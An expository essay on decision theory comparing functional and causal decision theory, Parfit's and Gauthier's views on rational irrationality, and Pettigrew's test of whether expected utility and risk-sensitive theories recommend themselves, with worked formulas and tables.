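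Yudkowsky had earlier drawn a finer distinction, by asking what one needs to know about an agent to calculate her payoff.

| What the payoff depends on | Example | Would a CDT agent switch theories beforehand? | Would an FDT agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts the agent has already performed | A patient chooses a medicine | No | No |
| What she does or would do in this problem | Newcomb's problem | Yes | No |
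| Which theory she follows | $1,000,000 for followers of EDT | Yes | Yes |

CDT is thus also stable if only the problems in the top row count. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because it makes payoffs depend on something besides the effects of the agent's acts. Whether stability favours FDT therefore depends on which problems count.

Yudkowsky defends the wider class with Derek Parfit's story of a traveller stranded in the desert. A selfish driver will rescue him only if she expects a reward once they reach town, and she is good at reading faces. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs her $20 and the reward is $100. If the traveller would refuse to pay once safe, she leaves him behind, whatever decision theory he follows. People do predict each other's behaviour with some success, and even slight accuracy can change which disposition leads to the best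 outcome.

This shows that an agent has practical reasons to care about the wider class, but not yet that someone who does badly in it has chosen irrationally. A causal decision theorist can agree that the traveller would be better off with a different disposition and still deny that paying after the rescue would be rational.

Nobody has found a precise definition of fairness that gives the intended results. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game in which someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who does the same as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. The game seems unfair to the FDT agent, even though its rules refer only to what each player does. A fair comparison would be with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general method for finding such counterparts. The game also threatens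 FDT's stability, because an FDT agent who could rewrite herself while the copy stayed the same could act differently from it and win.

### Schwarz's criticism of functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. FDT prescribes refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough, but anyone in this situation does far better by following CDT. FDT's followers do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive such threats.

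Schwarz accepts that the wider count makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that will gain the most utility over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory compares results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and that selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test. He admits he cannot prove that his test is the right one. The self-endorsement argument gives him no reason to change his mind, because it uses the engineer's standard from the start.

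One of FDT's defenders replied on the forum LessWrong that a person who receives the letter may be a hypothetical version of herself, whose behaviour the blackmailer is predicting. Her decision would then settle whether she is real. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument may work if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent, since she then can't tell whether she is inside it, but it doesn't work if the predictor only studied her character.

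Another of his examples is harder for FDT. A man must decide whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none. FDT therefore prescribes having children, and its followers lead miserable lives that followers of CDT avoid. The man would still exist if he adopted CDT, so an engineer designing him today would have no reason to give him FDT. FDT would nonetheless endorse itself, because it evaluates its output everywhere it is followed, including in the father's case.

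A commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because only the FDT follower risks never having existed. But in Schwarz's story the father follows FDT whichever theory the son uses, so both kinds of son owe their existence to the same decision. Another commenter thought the story was impossible because the father's existence did not depend on his own choice, so he had no reason to have children. Schwarz pointed out that the son only needs evidence that his father faced the same choice, and that this evidence may be misleading. Supporters of FDT could still call the problem unfair because the outcome depends on what someone else did.

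Schwarz expects this kind of answer and objects that whether a problem is fair depends on what it means for an outcome to depend on the agent's behaviour. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. FDT does best only on a third reading, which Schwarz considers tailored to it.

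In 2022 a commenter proposed a more neutral test, in which each decision problem is a program that takes a strategy as input and returns a score. A theory passes if it produces the highest-scoring strategy. This makes one part of fairness precise, because the score can't depend on which theory produced the strategy. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as success. In the blackmail case, FDT passes if the program starts before the prediction, but CDT passes if it starts when the letter arrives.

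Schwarz also denies that an engineer would need FDT to get good results. A CDT agent who was proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one who cared about her copy would cooperate with it. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. His proposal weakens the argument from results more than the argument from stability. A selfish CDT agent who expected blackmail would have reason to give herself this pride, so she would still want to rewrite herself, though she would change her values and keep her decision theory.

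Schwarz's remaining objection is that FDT does not say what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different value, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares concede. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that it recommended two boxes would imply both that box B was empty and that it held a million dollars. FDT also needs a rule for what to hold fixed. If the function gave a different answer to one problem, its answers to others might change too, and some acts could then look good only because of what the agent would do elsewhere. Until someone supplies these rules, the values in the five-step argument are undefined for FDT in many problems, including some choices between FDT and its rivals.

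## The view that a correct theory may recommend a different one

Before the predictor makes her forecast, CDT advises its followers to become people who will take one box. Many causal decision theorists accept this and deny that it counts against CDT. They think a theory can be correct even if people would do better to follow another one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defended this position at length for what he called the Self-interest Theory.

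### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

According to the Self-interest Theory, each person's one ultimate rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Under this theory, it is rational to do whatever has the greatest expected benefit for oneself, and irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Parfit calls someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him "never self-denying".

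A theory is indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives him makes him achieve them less well. Sometimes this happens because the person is incompetent. For example, a thief who steals whenever he thinks he will get away with it may keep getting caught, but Parfit blames the thief, not the theory. Parfit is more interested in people who never make such mistakes and are still worse off because they are never self-denying.

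Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked less hard and her books were slightly worse. However, she would only work less if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her and she would be less happy than she is now. If happiness is what makes her life go well, she is better off with a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests.

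The traveller stranded in the desert is in a similar position. In Parfit's original version, he cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that paying the driver will be worse for him once he is home. Deciding to pay would get him home, but Parfit says he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do.

Parfit denies that the Self-interest Theory fails in its own terms in these cases. It would fail if people suffered from following it. But under the theory, Kate should keep her strong desire, and the traveller should become trustworthy if he can. A doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate is not at fault if the patient refuses and dies. The theory does count being never self-denying as the most rational disposition, but it gives people the aim of having a good life rather than of being rational, and in these cases the most rational disposition gets in the way of that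 aim.

A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standards, people should believe a different theory. Suppose lie detectors became so good that nobody could deceive anyone else, and people could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. Under the Self-interest Theory, they should then acquire this belief, although it contradicts the theory. They might need hypnotists to change their minds and make them forget why. If everyone succeeded, nobody would believe the Self-interest Theory any more. Parfit argues that it could still be the best theory, because a theory's truth does not depend on whether anyone believes it. He finds it natural to hope that the best theory would recommend itself, but he sees no reason to assume that it does.

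The theory's advice would not support the new belief about promises either. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the new belief is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its advice is not evidence, since a false theory could also advise people to believe that the Earth is flat. CDT's advice to become a one-boxer likewise cannot support FDT, because if CDT is correct then FDT is not, and if CDT is incorrect then its advice is not evidence. Supporters of FDT can still cite the advice as an objection to CDT, but they then need the premise that a correct theory would not give it.

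### Making oneself irrational

Parfit's best-known example against this premise is Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they cannot identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

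The man therefore drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee.

On any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He uses it to reject the principle that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it cannot be irrational. The man has good reason to stay mad as long as the robber is in the house, yet his mad acts are irrational.

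A man in this state may not be making choices at all, but Kate overworks voluntarily and knows that it is bad for her.

Another objection is that no theory can require the impossible, and the man cannot avoid acting irrationally. He either irrationally refuses the drug or takes it and acts irrationally afterwards. Parfit answers that every plausible theory has this implication in the robbery case, so the implication cannot refute any of them. Pettigrew and his colleagues allow for such cases, because they object to conflicting advice only when the choice of strategy does not affect the problems the agent will face.

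### Gauthier's principle

Parfit's main opponent was David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier defends a version of this principle with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he does not care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, helping her will be work that brings him no benefit. If he always does what will be best for him from then on, he will not help her. He knows this now, so he cannot sincerely assure her that he will. She is a good judge of sincerity, so both harvest alone.

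Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about what he has reason to do. On Gauthier's account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. So it is rational for the farmer to return his neighbour's help, even though this no longer benefits him. Gauthier applies the same reasoning to the toxin puzzle, in which a person can earn a fortune merely by intending to drink something that will make her ill.

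Gauthier considers an objector, who he says might be Parfit, who thinks it would be rational for the farmer to convince himself, falsely, that he will have good reason to help. Gauthier traces this view to a mistaken comparison with belief. Truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how people form them, so a person can benefit from forming beliefs in a way that leads away from the truth. The objector assumes that acts have a similar standard, which is whether they are best for the agent at the time. Gauthier sees no need for one. The agent wants her life to go well, so he judges ways of deliberating by their overall effect, and acts by the ways of deliberating that support them. He admits that the objector's view is consistent, but thinks it a mistake to accept that rational deliberation defeats its own purpose when another account avoids this result.

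Gauthier's account does not entirely avoid this problem. He once argued that carrying out a failed threat can be rational, even in nuclear deterrence, but in 1994 he gave up this view for isolated threats. Suppose a farmer would rather maintain a shared lane alone than lose it, but threatens to stop maintaining it unless his neighbour does her part. If she ignores him and he carries out the threat, he will be worse off than if he had never made it. On Gauthier's revised view, an agent should stand by a commitment only if doing so leaves her at least as well off as if she had made none. Assurances usually pass this test because the other person has already helped, but failed threats normally do not.

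This test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose the farmer's life will go at level 5 if he harvests alone. If the neighbours help each other, it will go at level 8 with probability 0.8 and otherwise at level 0. Giving an assurance and keeping it whatever happens is worth (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 6.4 to him. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without giving it, so Gauthier's test lets him break it. His neighbour can foresee this. Helping him is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, less than the 9 she would get by working alone, so she refuses and he gets 5. He would do better with a way of deliberating that held him to his word even when he was unlucky.

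Gauthier proposes that the agent adopt a general policy of making and keeping such commitments, and weigh any one bad result against the benefits of the whole policy. This still excludes some threats that would be worth making, because carrying them out would do the agent more harm than the policy could ever make up for. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons lets an agent always expect to do best from the standpoint of every moment in her life. He therefore cannot reject Parfit's view merely because it sometimes makes rationality a disadvantage, and can claim only that his own account does so less often.

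### Parfit's counterexamples

In Parfit's main counterexample, two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The slave can free himself only by becoming someone who always ignores threats. He does, and the threats stop. Then the man with the bomb forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and both men die. Parfit agrees that it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, but thinks it was irrational to ignore this one.

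Gauthier at first accepted that refusing the coconut was rational. He later held that a disposition justifies an act only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The former slave loses this reason when he hears the threat.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by changing the story so that the man's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so even the revised principle supports refusing the coconut and dying just before the rescue. Gauthier's comparison with having adopted no policy seems to give the same result, because without a policy of ignoring threats the man would have died sooner.

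Gauthier could say instead that a disposition justifies an act only while having it benefits the agent. This gives the right answer about the coconut but no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer when he asks for help, but once his crops are in, he would be better off if he lost the disposition for just long enough to leave for Florida.

Gauthier and Parfit also disagreed about the robbery. Gauthier argued that the man's mad acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then supposed that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. In that case, the man achieves nothing by burning his manuscripts and beating his children, although the disposition that makes him do so is protecting his family. Gauthier's principle still implies that these acts are rational, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

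A similar dispute arose over nuclear deterrence. David Lewis agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but denied that retaliating would be rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate. On his view, any actual retaliation would be an unwelcome side effect, and one can accept a policy without approving of all its side effects.

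Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his view. But he conceded that if a demon rewarded people for having false beliefs about rationality, it would be rational to hold those beliefs even though they were false. So the benefits of accepting his view cannot show that it is true.

The coconut case is very similar to the blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares use to support FDT. An updateless agent refuses to hand over the coconut if ignoring threats was the best policy according to her prior credences. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that this refusal is irrational has a reason to reject updateless theories, however stable they are. Supporters of these theories have to say that refusing was rational and that the man was unlucky.

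### Rewards for irrationality

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that a good predictor of behaviour can reward people for being irrational. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, prefers to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", because the act does not cause the reward. By the time a two-boxer chooses, the predictor has probably left box B empty, so the most she can get is $1,000. The philosopher James Joyce added in 1999 that she may wish she were the kind of person the predictor rewards, but that this gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

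A causal decision theorist can therefore say that it is rational to become a one-boxer before the forecast but still irrational to take only one box. Someone who made herself a one-boxer would be like the man who took the drug.

Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must accept that the predictor rewards irrationality, and regretfully concluded that they can consistently deny it. Followers of EDT think that taking one box is rational, so they think the predictor rewards rational people. They can say the same about any reliable predictor whose scheme they know, because a large enough reward for an act makes performing it good evidence of being rich, and EDT then prescribes it. The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality thus shows that two-boxers are consistent, but it gives one-boxers no reason to join them. Yet followers of EDT need the same reply when both boxes are transparent, because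 they then take both and usually end up poorer.

Some causal theorists have looked for a better answer. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents a dialogue in which a two-boxer arrives at a new causal theory and concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, not how much she has. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever the agent would otherwise have received, whereas the million comes from the predictor. A one-boxer could answer that her disposition created the million, so the two sides would still disagree about what she deserves credit for.

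Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades before he came to find the usual defence of two-boxing self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing if we distinguish the agent's decision from the act that follows it. The act comes too late to affect the forecast, but the decision may come earlier and cause both the act and the forecast. In that case, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill box B. Spohn compares this with a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer. CDT then advises against having the desire, and so against smoking.

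If he is right, causal theorists don't have to say that the predictor rewards irrationality. But his argument works only if the agent was committed to one-boxing before the forecast, perhaps without ever having thought about it, and he admits that this may be its weak point. It doesn't help someone who is still undecided when she sees the boxes.

### Criteria and procedures

Distinguishing a criterion of rational acts from a procedure for making decisions clarifies the causal theorist's position. As a criterion, CDT is the claim that an act is rational only if no alternative has better expected effects. As a procedure, it is an algorithm that estimates the effects of each available act and selects the best. The criterion also applies to the choice of a procedure, and it may favour a procedure other than CDT. An engineer who accepts the criterion and expects her robot to meet predictors like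 Newcomb's should build it to take one box. She can then say that she was rational to build it that way and that it acts irrationally when it leaves the $1,000.

She might therefore build the same robot as an engineer who accepts FDT. If FDT is only a proposal about which procedures to build, the two theories are not rivals. However, many supporters of FDT and the updateless theories also mean them as criteria of rational action, on which an act is rational only if it comes from the procedure that would do best if the agent always followed it. This contradicts CDT's criterion, and showing that CDT recommends a different procedure does not settle which criterion is correct.

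Supporters of FDT sometimes reply that CDT recommends more than a convenient shortcut. A person who follows rules of thumb for causal reasons can return to causal reasoning when the rules fail. But a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors has to give up causal reasoning about them altogether, because they would foresee any return to it. This makes CDT more thoroughly self-effacing, though Parfit's argument already allows that a theory can be correct even if nobody should believe it.

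### Whether this answers the argument by contradiction

Pettigrew's argument by contradiction depends on the premise that it cannot be irrational to use the correct theory. Using a theory may mean choosing the options it permits or being the kind of person who does so. These can have different effects, as in the robbery, where the robber responds to the man's state of mind and the man gains by ceasing to be someone who chooses rationally. The premise is therefore false when being someone who uses a theory has effects beyond those of the person's choices.

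For the causal theorist, Newcomb's problem is another case of this kind. The predictor responds to the agent's disposition before she acts, and her act cannot affect the contents of the box. Supporters of FDT do not separate the disposition from the choice, because they hold that the forecast and the choice depend on the same mathematical function. Whether Parfit's reply protects CDT in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on whether the two can be separated, which supporters of CDT and FDT already disagree about.

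Pettigrew's own cases are harder to answer with this reply, because his test counts only the options that a theory's users pick. Under the investor's theory, she should instruct her broker to buy the safe stock, but buy the risky one if she makes the choice herself. Parfit attributes the bad effects of being never self-denying to the disposition rather than to the acts. But the investor's disposition to choose the risky stock has no effects except through what she buys. A defender of her theory also cannot blame incompetence, as a defender of the Self-interest Theory can with the thief, because the investor applies her theory perfectly.

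A defender of her theory can repeat that a theory may be true without recommending itself. This shows that Pettigrew's premise needs an argument, but it does not explain how a strategy can be irrational when every pick in it is rational and it has no other effects. The best explanation available is that the investor faces different risks at the two times. When she instructs the broker, the risky stock offers only a 10% chance of £5 million, and a cautious theory may give little weight to such an unlikely gain. Once she knows she has the choice, the chance is 10 in 11, and the same theory may give the gain enough weight to justify the risk.

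## Expected utility and risk-sensitive theories under their own test

The investor's theory reverses its advice because her chance of making £5 million changes once she knows she has the choice. Expected utility theory never reverses its advice in this way, provided the agent's choices are independent of the state of the world. Choices that are evidence about the state, as in Newcomb's problem, raise separate difficulties.

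### Why expected utility theory recommends itself

In Pettigrew's version of the test, the agent chooses between theories without knowing which decision problem *D* she will face, the state of the world *s*, or how she will break a tie (*k*). Given *D* and *k*, a theory *T* leads her to a single option, *T*(*D*, *k*).

Suppose that her credences treat *D*, *s* and *k* as independent. The expected utility of using *T* is then

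V(*T*) = Σ P(*k*) × ∫ [ Σ P(*s*) × u(*T*(*D*, *k*), *s*) ] dμ(*D*),

where the outer sum runs over tie-breaks, the inner sum runs over states of the world, and μ is her probability distribution over decision problems. The proof has three steps:

1. For any given *D* and *k*, the expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the option that *T* picks in *D*.
2. Expected utility theory picks an option with the highest expected utility in *D*, so no other theory gives a larger number in the brackets.
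3. This holds for every *D* and *k*. V(*T*) is an average of these numbers, so no theory has a higher V than expected utility theory.

The second step assumes that P(*s*) is the same whichever option she picks, so the proof does not cover Newcomb's problem. It also assumes that she compares theories using the same credences she will use to choose.

Pettigrew and colleagues strengthen the result in two ways. They prove that a strategy does strictly worse if it has a positive probability of picking an option with less than the highest expected utility. Expected utility theory therefore permits every strategy that follows it, and the only others it permits are those that depart from it with probability zero. They also drop the assumption that the decision problem is independent of the state. For example, an offer of cheap flood insurance may be evidence that the river is safe. If the agent conditionalises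 on the offer, the proof still works with P(*s* given *D*) in place of P(*s*).

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, whereas someone who follows a risk-sensitive theory sometimes expects to.

### A bet at an unknown price

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak borrows two characters from her critic Rachael Briggs. Eulalie maximises expected utility, and Rhoda follows Buchak's own theory. Suppose each will have the chance to buy a bet that pays 1 if a certain event occurs and nothing otherwise. They don't yet know the price *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

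If Eulalie's credence in the event is *p*, then buying at a known price *t* has an expected utility of *p* − *t*, so she buys whenever the price is below *p*. Before she knows the price, she can ask which threshold *c* would be best. Buying at every price below *c* has an expected utility of

∫₀ᶜ (*p* − *t*) d*t* = *pc* − *c*²/2.

This is highest when *c* = *p*, the threshold she would use anyway. For *p* = 0.5, the maximum is 0.125. Any other threshold lowers the value by (*c* − *p*)²/2, which has the same form as a penalty forecasters use to score predictions.

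Buchak designed risk-weighted expected utility theory for people who care about more than averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* explains Buchak's motive as a concern for a gamble's global features, such as its minimum, its maximum and its spread. To value a gamble on her theory, one puts its possible utilities in order from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, and calculates

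*u*₁ + r(P(at least *u*₂)) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + r(P(at least *u*ₙ)) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The risk function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. It is continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A convex function such as *x*² makes the agent risk-averse, because it gives less weight to improvements that she may not get. A concave function makes her risk-seeking.

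Rhoda's risk function is r(*x*) = *x*². Suppose her credence in the event is 0.5. Once she knows the price *t*, buying is worth −*t* + 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 − *t* to her, so she buys at prices below 0.25.

Now suppose she evaluates a threshold *c* before learning the price. Her worst possible result is −*c*, from buying at a price just below the threshold and losing. She then adds every improvement on this result, weighted by the square of her probability of doing better than the level *u* in question:

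- Between −*c* and 0, she does better than *u* unless she pays at least −*u* and loses, so the probability is 1 − (*c* + *u*)/2. This range contributes *c* − *c*²/2 + *c*³/12.
- Between 0 and 1 − *c*, she does better than *u* only if she buys and wins, which has probability *c*/2. This range contributes (1 − *c*) × *c*²/4.
- Between 1 − *c* and 1, she does better than *u* only if she wins after paying less than 1 − *u*, which has probability (1 − *u*)/2. This range contributes *c*³/12.

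Adding these to −*c* gives −*c*²/4 − *c*³/12, which is negative for every threshold above 0.

| Strategy | Value to Eulalie | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buy below 0.1 | 0.045 | −0.003 |
| Buy below 0.25 | 0.094 | −0.017 |
| Buy below 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.073 |
| Always buy | 0 | −0.333 |

Under her theory, Rhoda should buy the bet at any price below 0.25, but the theory also ranks this strategy below never buying. She would pay up to 0.017 to avoid being offered the bet, even though she would be free to decline it.

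Her attitude to risk is the same at both times, but she applies it to different probabilities. When she knows the price and considers buying, she has an even chance of winning. Squaring that chance gives the win a weight of 1/4 and leaves 3/4 for the loss, so the loss counts three times as much. Before she knows the price, she has a 1/8 chance of buying and winning, and a 1/8 chance of buying and losing. The win now gets a weight of (1/8)² = 1/64 and the loss gets 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64, so the loss counts fifteen times as much. For Eulalie, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

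The disagreement can also go the other way. For a credence of *p*, Rhoda values a threshold *c* at

(*p*² + *p* − 1)*c*² + ((1 − *p*)² − 2*p*²)*c*³/3.

If *p* = 0.8, she buys below 0.64 once she knows the price, but before she knows it she would prefer a threshold of about 0.71, which is closer to Eulalie's 0.8. Buying below 0.64 already gives her about a 51% chance of winning, and the square of a probability rises faster when the probability is higher, so a further chance of winning counts for more than it would on its own.

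An exception lies between these cases, at *p* = √3 − 1 (about 0.732). Here Rhoda buys at known prices below about 0.536, and this is also the threshold she judges best before learning the price. On every version of Buchak's theory, an agent buys below some threshold in this case, so Rhoda prefers no other version to her own. In his 2025 lecture, Pettigrew says that for a bet at an unknown price like this one, users of Buchak's theory who are not risk-neutral always prefer another version, whatever their credence. His claim is slightly too strong, although this is the only exception for Rhoda's risk function when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

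### What is proved and what is computed

Every theory that violates the Independence Axiom undermines itself given some uncertainty about future decisions. Suppose a theory prefers option *a* to option *b*, but reverses this preference when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option, *c*. Suppose also that an agent will either choose between *a* and *b* or receive *c*, and that her credence that she will face the choice equals the probability of *a* and *b* in their respective mixtures. The strategy of picking *a* then gives her the same prospects as the mixture containing *a*, and the strategy of picking *b* gives her the same prospects as the mixture containing *b*. Because the theory prefers the mixture containing *b*, it forbids the strategy of picking *a*, even though it requires her to pick *a* when the choice arises.

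Pettigrew and colleagues assume that the theory's ranking depends only on the probabilities and utilities of outcomes, and that the reversal is strict. If the theory ranks the mixtures equally, they add a small bonus to one option to break the tie.

They show how this works for the investor whichever stock her theory favours. If it favours the risky stock, the earlier example applies, in which she receives £1 million if she has no choice. If it favours the safe one, suppose instead that she receives nothing if she has no choice. Her two strategies then match the other pair of gambles in Allais's example, where the usual preference is for the risky stock. A theory that endorses both of Allais's preferences therefore fails the test in both cases.

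Buchak's theory violates Independence for every risk function except the neutral one, so every non-neutral version fails its own test for some uncertainty about decisions. But the probabilities in the investor's case were chosen to produce a failure, so the case doesn't settle whether the theory also fails when an agent's uncertainty is more natural. Most of the evidence on that question comes from numerical calculations.

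Pettigrew considered an agent who will choose between two options. The utility of each option depends on which of two states obtains. All four utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she thinks every combination is equally likely. Her credence in the first state is 0.3, and her risk function is *x*ᵐ for some exponent *m*. Pettigrew calculated which other exponents she would rather use.

| Her exponent | Attitude to risk | Exponents she prefers to her own |
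|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk-seeking | Between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | Risk-seeking | Between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1 | Neutral | None |
| 1.5 | Risk-averse | Between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Risk-averse | Between 1.2 and 2 |

Every agent who is not neutral would prefer to be less extreme. The two risk-seekers prefer expected utility theory to their own, since their ranges include 1. The two risk-averse agents don't prefer it, so they reject their own version without accepting Eulalie's.

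Pettigrew found the same failure for every exponent from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, except 1. He notes that some other risk function might recommend itself. The test would then restrict the permissible attitudes to risk without refuting the whole theory. Rhoda's exception gives little reason to expect this, because the same risk function passes at a credence of 0.732 but fails at 0.5.

The preference for moderation is not universal either. Pettigrew considered an agent who will face a bet at an unknown price. For several distributions that make some prices more likely than others, he found that an agent with exponent 2 prefers an exponent of 2.1, which is more cautious. He also tried a differently shaped risk function, *x*ⁿ/(*x*ⁿ + (1 − *x*)ⁿ), with all prices equally likely and a credence of 0.2, and found that agents with *n* = 0.5, 2 or 3 all preferred versions closer to neutral.

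Such calculations can mislead if they compare too few alternatives. In an earlier blog post, *More on self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew reports that two risk functions appeared to recommend themselves until he compared them with others closer to neutral.

The 2025 paper by Pettigrew and colleagues covers many more cases. It again assumes two options and two states, but varies the credence from 0.1 to 0.9 and uses fifteen exponents. It draws the utilities independently from one of 25 beta distributions, which can favour high, low or middling values. In all 3,375 combinations, the theory prefers some strategy that conflicts with its own advice. Pettigrew and colleagues say they have no general theorem, so someone who expects choices among many options, or whose attitude to risk is not a power function, could still avoid this conflict.

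### Weighted-linear utility

Weighted-linear utility theory, which goes back to work by the economist Soo Hong Chew in 1983, takes account of risk in a different way. It gives each outcome a weight that depends on how good the outcome is, whereas in Buchak's theory the weight depends on how the outcome ranks within the gamble. The value of a gamble is

Σ *p*ᵢ w(*u*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ ÷ Σ *p*ᵢ w(*u*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of an outcome with utility *u*ᵢ and w is the weight function. Someone who is risk-averse gives larger weights to worse outcomes. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility.

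Pettigrew lists this theory with Buchak's as sometimes strongly self-undermining, meaning that it forbids every strategy that follows it. The general argument about Independence explains why, since unequal weights can produce Allais's preferences.

The bet at an unknown price shows how small the failure can be. Take a credence of 0.5 and the weight function w(*u*) = 3 − *u*. Once the agent knows the price, she buys if it is below √2 − 1, or about 0.4142. Before she knows it, her best threshold is about 0.4164. The numerator of the formula is highest at 0.4142, but the denominator, the total weight, is still falling there, so a slightly higher threshold does better, by less than 0.00001.

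Under Pettigrew's argument by contradiction, this difference would refute the theory, however small it is. It hardly matters under his other main argument, that a theory serves its users badly, because nobody would notice the loss.

### Buchak's replies to earlier objections

Before proposing the self-recommendation test, Pettigrew argued that Rhoda's valuations are bad estimates. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails, or get 50 without betting. A winning bet gives her 100 and a losing bet gives her 0. Eulalie values each bet at 50, but Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors of Eulalie's valuations add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, and those of Rhoda's to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250.

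Buchak answers that Rhoda has no reason to count all errors equally, because she cares more about being right when things go badly. Rhoda also uses the value of an act to rank it as a means to her ends, not to forecast its result. Buchak concedes that her theory cannot describe an agent as simply trying to estimate the values of acts accurately.

This is a good reply to an argument that measures Rhoda's valuations by a standard she rejects, but it does not help with the self-recommendation test, which uses her own risk function to evaluate strategies.

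Pettigrew had also suggested that Rhoda is really maximising expected utility, if we let the utility of an outcome depend on the gamble in which it occurs. If so, the theorem for expected utility might seem to apply to her too. Buchak objects that the new utilities make little sense. In a gamble with a 30% chance of utility 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6, the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest. Subtracting 5 from all the original utilities should change nothing important, but if we do that first, the best outcome has the highest new utility.

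Even if the redescription made sense, it would not help Rhoda. The theorem assumes that an option has the same utility whether she evaluates it alone or as part of a strategy, but the redescribed utilities change with the gamble.

### Choosing a strategy and keeping to it

Briggs argues that Rhoda sometimes forgoes a strategy that would certainly have been better for her. Rhoda prefers a guaranteed million to Allais's risky gamble, even with a small bonus added to the gamble. Before she chooses, someone offers her that bonus together with free information about the lottery. She foresees that, whatever she learns, she will then be willing to take the gamble, so she turns down the offer. But if she had accepted it and still taken the million, she would have had the million and the bonus.

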